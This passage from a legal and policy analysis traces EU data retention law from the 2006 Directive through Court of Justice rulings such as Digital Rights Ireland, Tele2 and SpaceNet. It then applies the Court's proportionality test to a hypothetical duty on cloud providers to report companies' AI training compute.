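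After the Madrid bombings of March 2004, France, Ireland, Sweden and the United Kingdom proposed that providers keep the data for one to three years. Provider associations, including EuroISPA for internet companies and ETNO for the large telephone companies, preferred "data preservation", in which the police order a provider to keep the records it already has on a particular suspect. If governments insisted on storing everyone's data, the associations wanted short retention periods, reimbursement, and no duty to create records that providers had no business use for.

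Internet providers got part of what they asked for. The maximum retention period fell from three years to two. A Council of the European Union paper from October 2005 records a dispute over whether companies should keep data they "generated or processed" or only data they "generated and processed". Governments chose "or", the broader version, but the duty still covered only data that arose from supplying the provider's own service. According to the European Parliament's summary, a company had to keep records of unsuccessful calls only if it already stored them. Privacy campaigners and many members of Parliament also wanted a narrower law, so these limits can't be credited to the providers alone.

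The providers lost the dispute over reimbursement. The European Commission had proposed that governments reimburse their additional costs, but the governments deleted the clause. Some countries then paid part of the costs and others paid nothing. In 2005, large telephone companies had estimated the initial investment at about €180 million each. A study that the Commission cited in 2011 estimated that a storage system for an internet provider with half a million customers would cost about €375,000 in the first year, or 75 cents per customer. The two estimates concern networks of very different sizes, so the second doesn't disprove the first, but it suggests that an ordinary internet provider could afford the storage.

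Film and music companies also lobbied Parliament to let authorities use the data against piracy, but the Directive limited its purpose to serious crime. Parliament approved the law in December 2005, less than three months after the Commission proposed it.

### The 2014 ruling, step by step

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the judgment that ended the Directive, lists as claimants an Irish civil-liberties group, the government of the Austrian province of Carinthia, and more than 11,000 individuals. It lists no telephone or internet company among the claimants or those who submitted arguments.

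The Court first found that the Directive interfered with the rights to private life and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Storing the data was an interference by itself, and access by the authorities was a second one. Nobody had to show that the data were sensitive or that storing them had harmed anyone. The Court called the interference particularly serious because the records together can reveal a person's habits, movements and relationships, and because people who don't know when officials might look at their data may feel constantly watched.

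The Court then found that the Directive did not destroy the essence of either right, because providers kept no content and had to follow some data-protection rules. No public interest could have justified destroying that essence. The Court also accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help. The claimants had argued that criminals could avoid the system by communicating anonymously, but the Court replied that this made the system less effective but not unsuitable.

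The Directive failed on necessity. Because the interference was so serious, the Court required clear rules that limited it to what was strictly necessary, and found four gaps:

- The Directive covered everyone, including people with no connection to any crime and people bound by professional secrecy.
- It set no objective limit on officials' access and required no prior approval by a court or independent body.
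- It allowed storage for up to two years without distinguishing between types of data by their usefulness.
- It let providers consider cost when choosing their security measures, and did not require them to keep the data inside the EU.

The fourth gap concerns providers most directly. A law that makes companies hold sensitive records cannot let them choose the level of protection according to what they can afford. The case note *Privacy Is More Than Just a Seven-Letter Word* explains that the Directive was invalid from the day it entered into force. But the national laws implementing it remained in force until someone challenged them.

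### Tele2 and SpaceNet

The next day, Tele2, a telephone and internet company, told the Swedish regulator that it would stop storing data and would delete what it had. The police complained, a government-appointed expert concluded that Swedish law was still valid, and in June 2014 the regulator ordered Tele2 to resume storing data. Tele2 sued to cancel the order.

Sweden's law had stricter rules on access than the Directive and set a fixed retention period of six months. But in December 2016 the Court of Justice held that EU law did not allow a country to make providers store all customers' traffic and location data to fight crime, however strict its rules on access. A country could require targeted storage to fight serious crime, limited for example to certain people or places. A Stockholm court then cancelled the order against Tele2, and Sweden passed a narrower law in 2019.

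Tele2 had a commercial interest in winning, because it saved storage costs and could tell customers that it had defended their privacy. The commercial appeal of privacy was clearer at Bahnhof, a smaller Swedish provider. When the regulator threatened to fine it in 2014, Bahnhof resumed storage but offered its customers a free VPN, which made the stored records much less informative.

SpaceNet, a Munich internet provider, and Telekom Deutschland, Germany's largest telephone company, challenged a 2015 German law, seeking a declaration that they did not have to store their customers' data. The trade association eco supported SpaceNet and had estimated that the law would cost the industry about €600 million. Germany argued that the law was much milder than the Directive because it exempted email and required storage of traffic data for only ten weeks and location data for only four.

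In September 2022 the Court ruled for the providers. Even four weeks of location data can show where someone lives, works and worships. SpaceNet already had the exemption that mattered most to it. In June 2017, days before the duty to retain data was due to begin, a German appeal court had ruled that the company need not comply, and the regulator announced that it would not enforce the law against anyone.

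By 2022 the Court had settled which records a government could order providers to keep.

| Records | To fight serious crime | To counter a genuine, serious threat to national security |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | No | Yes, for a limited period and subject to review |
| Traffic and location data for selected people or places | Yes | Yes |
| Internet (IP) addresses of everyone who goes online | Yes, for a limited period | Yes |
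| Customers' names and contact details | Yes, and for ordinary crime | Yes |
| A suspect's existing records, preserved by order | Yes | Yes |

The last row is close to what provider associations had proposed before 2006. In all these cases the Court relied on customers' rights, and the providers' costs played little part. The companies could sue because the duty to retain data fell on them, while few customers would have known what a provider stored about them or could have afforded years of litigation. The arguments would have had the same merit coming from a charity. But a company has an incentive to defend its customers' rights in court only when doing so would also lower its own costs. Tele2 had no similar reason to sue over data it collected for its own marketing.

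### When cost counted

In Scarlet Extended v SABAM (2011), the provider's costs helped to decide the case. SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for composers and authors, had persuaded a Brussels court to order the internet provider Scarlet to stop its customers from exchanging SABAM's music. Scarlet would have had to examine all its customers' traffic, recognise files containing protected works, determine which exchanges were illegal and block them.

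The Court of Justice ruled out the order because it amounted to general monitoring, which EU law already prohibited. The order also failed to balance copyright against Scarlet's freedom to conduct a business, because Scarlet would have had to run a complicated, costly and permanent system at its own expense. The court considered customers' rights too, since the filter would have analysed their communications and might have blocked lawful files.

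Cost alone is a weaker defence. In 2014 the Court allowed an Austrian order that required a provider to block one named website. Complying also cost money, but the Court allowed the order partly because the provider could choose how to block the site.

The ban on general monitoring is now in Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied to intermediaries of all sizes since February 2024. No authority may generally oblige intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. The Act lists cloud computing among the services that can count as hosting, so the ban probably protects many compute providers. The ban still permits orders about specific content. A later EU law could also create an exception, because it would have the same legal rank as the Act, but the courts could test that law against the Charter.

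### IP addresses and the search for a new law

An internet provider assigns an IP address to each customer's connection, and the police often need to know who had a particular address at a particular time. In April 2024 the Court ruled on a French system for warning people who shared films and music illegally. It held that a country may require providers to store everyone's IP addresses to fight even ordinary offences, if technical rules keep the addresses so separate from other data that nobody can draw precise conclusions about people's private lives. The ruling gave the film and music industries part of what they had sought in 2005.

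Lawyers and officials disagree about how much the ruling changed. According to heise online's *Data Retention*, the Commission and most member states think it made data retention possible again. Ehmann (2026), in *Reworking data protection and data retention*, writes for eco that it only specified the conditions for access. The wider reading gained some support in September 2026 from Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose opinions advise the judges but do not bind them. The Court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) reports his view that strict separation could justify general storage of other traffic and location data too. But he thought Belgium's 2022 law was invalid, because it required no such separation and let providers decide which data to keep and when to extend the retention period.

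The European Commission asked for evidence on a new data retention law between 21 May and 18 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation to inform an impact assessment*. Bird & Bird's *Time to revisit data retention?* reports over 5,000 responses, many strongly opposed. In *Comments on an EU Initiative on Retention of Data by Service Providers*, Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent large operators, complain that national retention periods range from 6 to 72 months and ask that any new rules let companies decide how and where in Europe to store the data.

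The Commission had planned to finish its impact assessment early in 2026 and perhaps propose a law by mid-year. The assessment was still unpublished in July, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) attributes the growing doubt about a proposal to reservations from at least one influential member state. The Commission appears not to have proposed a law by the end of November.

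Some countries have drafted their own data retention laws. Nicolas (2026), in *Bundesregierung*, describes a German bill that would make providers keep records for three months of which customer had which IP address. Experts disagreed sharply about the bill at a hearing in October, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026), and it was still before parliament in mid-November. ERR News' *Estonia weighs limits on bulk communications‑data retention* reports that Estonia's justice ministry drafted a law to end bulk storage of telephone traffic and location data, but withdrew it in the summer for more work.

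After twenty years of debate, there is still little evidence of how well data retention works. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite a 2020 study in which police could not say in how many cases the data had been decisive. A 2026 study of 11 countries found that crime fell at least a year after retention began, apparently because people felt watched rather than because the police caught more criminals. Supporters would find it awkward to rely on this finding, since the feeling of constant surveillance was one of the Court's reasons for calling the interference serious. The evidence on how long to keep data is clearer. In figures from 2011, around 90% of the data that police requested were no more than six months old, which makes two years of storage hard to justify for most cases.

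### Applying the test to a compute report

Suppose an EU law required cloud providers to report once a year on any company that had used more than 10 million H100 chip-hours, or the equivalent on other chips, within 12 months. The report would contain only the company's name and its total usage. At $2 per chip-hour, that company would have spent more than $20 million. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 14 million chip-hours even at the H100's peak 8-bit speed, so a company that completed one within a year on one provider's machines would always be reported.

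The privacy argument against compute monitoring is weakest when only an annual total is reported, because this would interfere with privacy only slightly. Data-protection rights mainly belong to people, and a company can invoke them only where its name identifies someone. Companies do have some right to privacy. In the Irish stage of the 2014 case, the judge saw no reason to deny them confidential communication, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-293/12, Digital Rights Ireland*. But an annual total reveals no communication, and nobody could reconstruct a person's life from it.

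Enforcing the EU AI Act would be a legitimate purpose for the report. Developers must notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and providers' figures would help it check whether they had done so. Fighting crime would be a weaker purpose, because training a large model is lawful. The report would have flaws, since some customers would split their work between providers and others would appear only because they ran a finished model for the public. It would still be suitable for enforcing the Act, because the Court did not require a perfect system in 2014.

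The compute report would differ most from the Directive on necessity, because it would cover a small group of companies selected by a fact connected to the law's purpose. A challenger could argue that developers' own declarations, or targeted requests to providers about a suspected company, would intrude less. That argument is weak against an annual total, because declarations need independent verification and targeted requests work only once someone suspects a company. Scarlet's objection about cost would also carry little weight, since the figures are already on the invoices.

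A 2024 ruling supports this conclusion. The Court upheld an EU duty on tax advisers and other intermediaries to report certain cross-border tax arrangements. It accepted that the duty intruded on clients' affairs, but found the intrusion limited and justified. Lawyers bound by professional secrecy had won an exemption from part of that duty in 2022, but cloud providers are not bound by comparable secrecy.

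The treatment of business secrets is less clear, since a developer's compute total can be commercially sensitive. EU trade secrets law allows disclosure to authorities where another law requires it, so confidentiality would not block the report, but it would limit what the authority could do with it afterwards. Publishing figures by company would need a separate justification, while permanent secrecy could face the transparency objections that legal scholars have raised against the EU's confidentiality clause for data-centre energy figures. Restricting access at first and publishing industry-wide totals would probably satisfy both concerns.

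Small customers would rarely exceed 10 million chip-hours, but a well-funded start-up could. If its name included the owner's surname, data-protection law would apply. The authority could handle this with ordinary safeguards, such as a fixed deletion date and a right to correct mistakes.

The hardest question is whether the police may use the reports. A fraud investigator might want to know how a company with no declared income had paid for $20 million of computing. The Court allows authorities to use stored traffic and location data only for the original purpose or a more important one. Mildebrath and González Vidal describe doubts about a French practice that appears to let criminal investigators use data that providers had stored for national security. Judges might apply a looser rule to compute totals because the totals reveal much less than traffic and location data. If the law left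 this open, it would invite the same dispute, so it should name the authorities that may see the reports and require a court order for anyone else.

### A lower threshold, or inspection of the work

The threshold of 10 million chip-hours would miss many models that developers must notify under the AI Act. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours at the useful speed in the earlier billing example, and only 1.4 million at peak 8-bit speed. To be sure of catching them all, the threshold would have to be 1.4 million chip-hours, which cost about $2.8 million. The report would then include more companies that only run finished models. This version would probably pass too, because those companies would still be sizeable businesses and the link to the AI Act would give the legislature a specific reason for the figure.

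A threshold of 10,000 chip-hours would be much harder to defend. Running eight chips for 53 days would exceed it and cost about $20,000. The reports would name university spin-offs, sole traders and researchers who could not train a notifiable model. As with the 2006 Directive, most of the people covered would have no connection to the law's purpose.

A law that made providers inspect code, training data or models would change both the first and last steps of the test. Training data can include private messages and medical records, so the interference would be serious. In 2015 the Court held that general access by authorities to the content of electronic communications violates the essence of the right to private life, so no public interest can justify it. Customers' files on rented servers are not always communications, so the ruling might not apply in full. Routine inspection of every customer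 would still conflict with the ban on general monitoring. It would also conflict with the reasoning in Scarlet, because it would need a permanent and costly system. An order to examine one suspected customer's work would be more likely to be upheld.

Software that analysed power use and network traffic to detect training runs would be less intrusive than inspection, but more intrusive than examining invoices. In the nearest precedent, the Court allowed automated analysis of everyone's stored communications data only for national security, for a limited time and with a person reviewing each positive result. Power readings reveal far less about anyone's private life, so judges might not insist on all of these limits. Human review would still be sensible because of such software's error rates.
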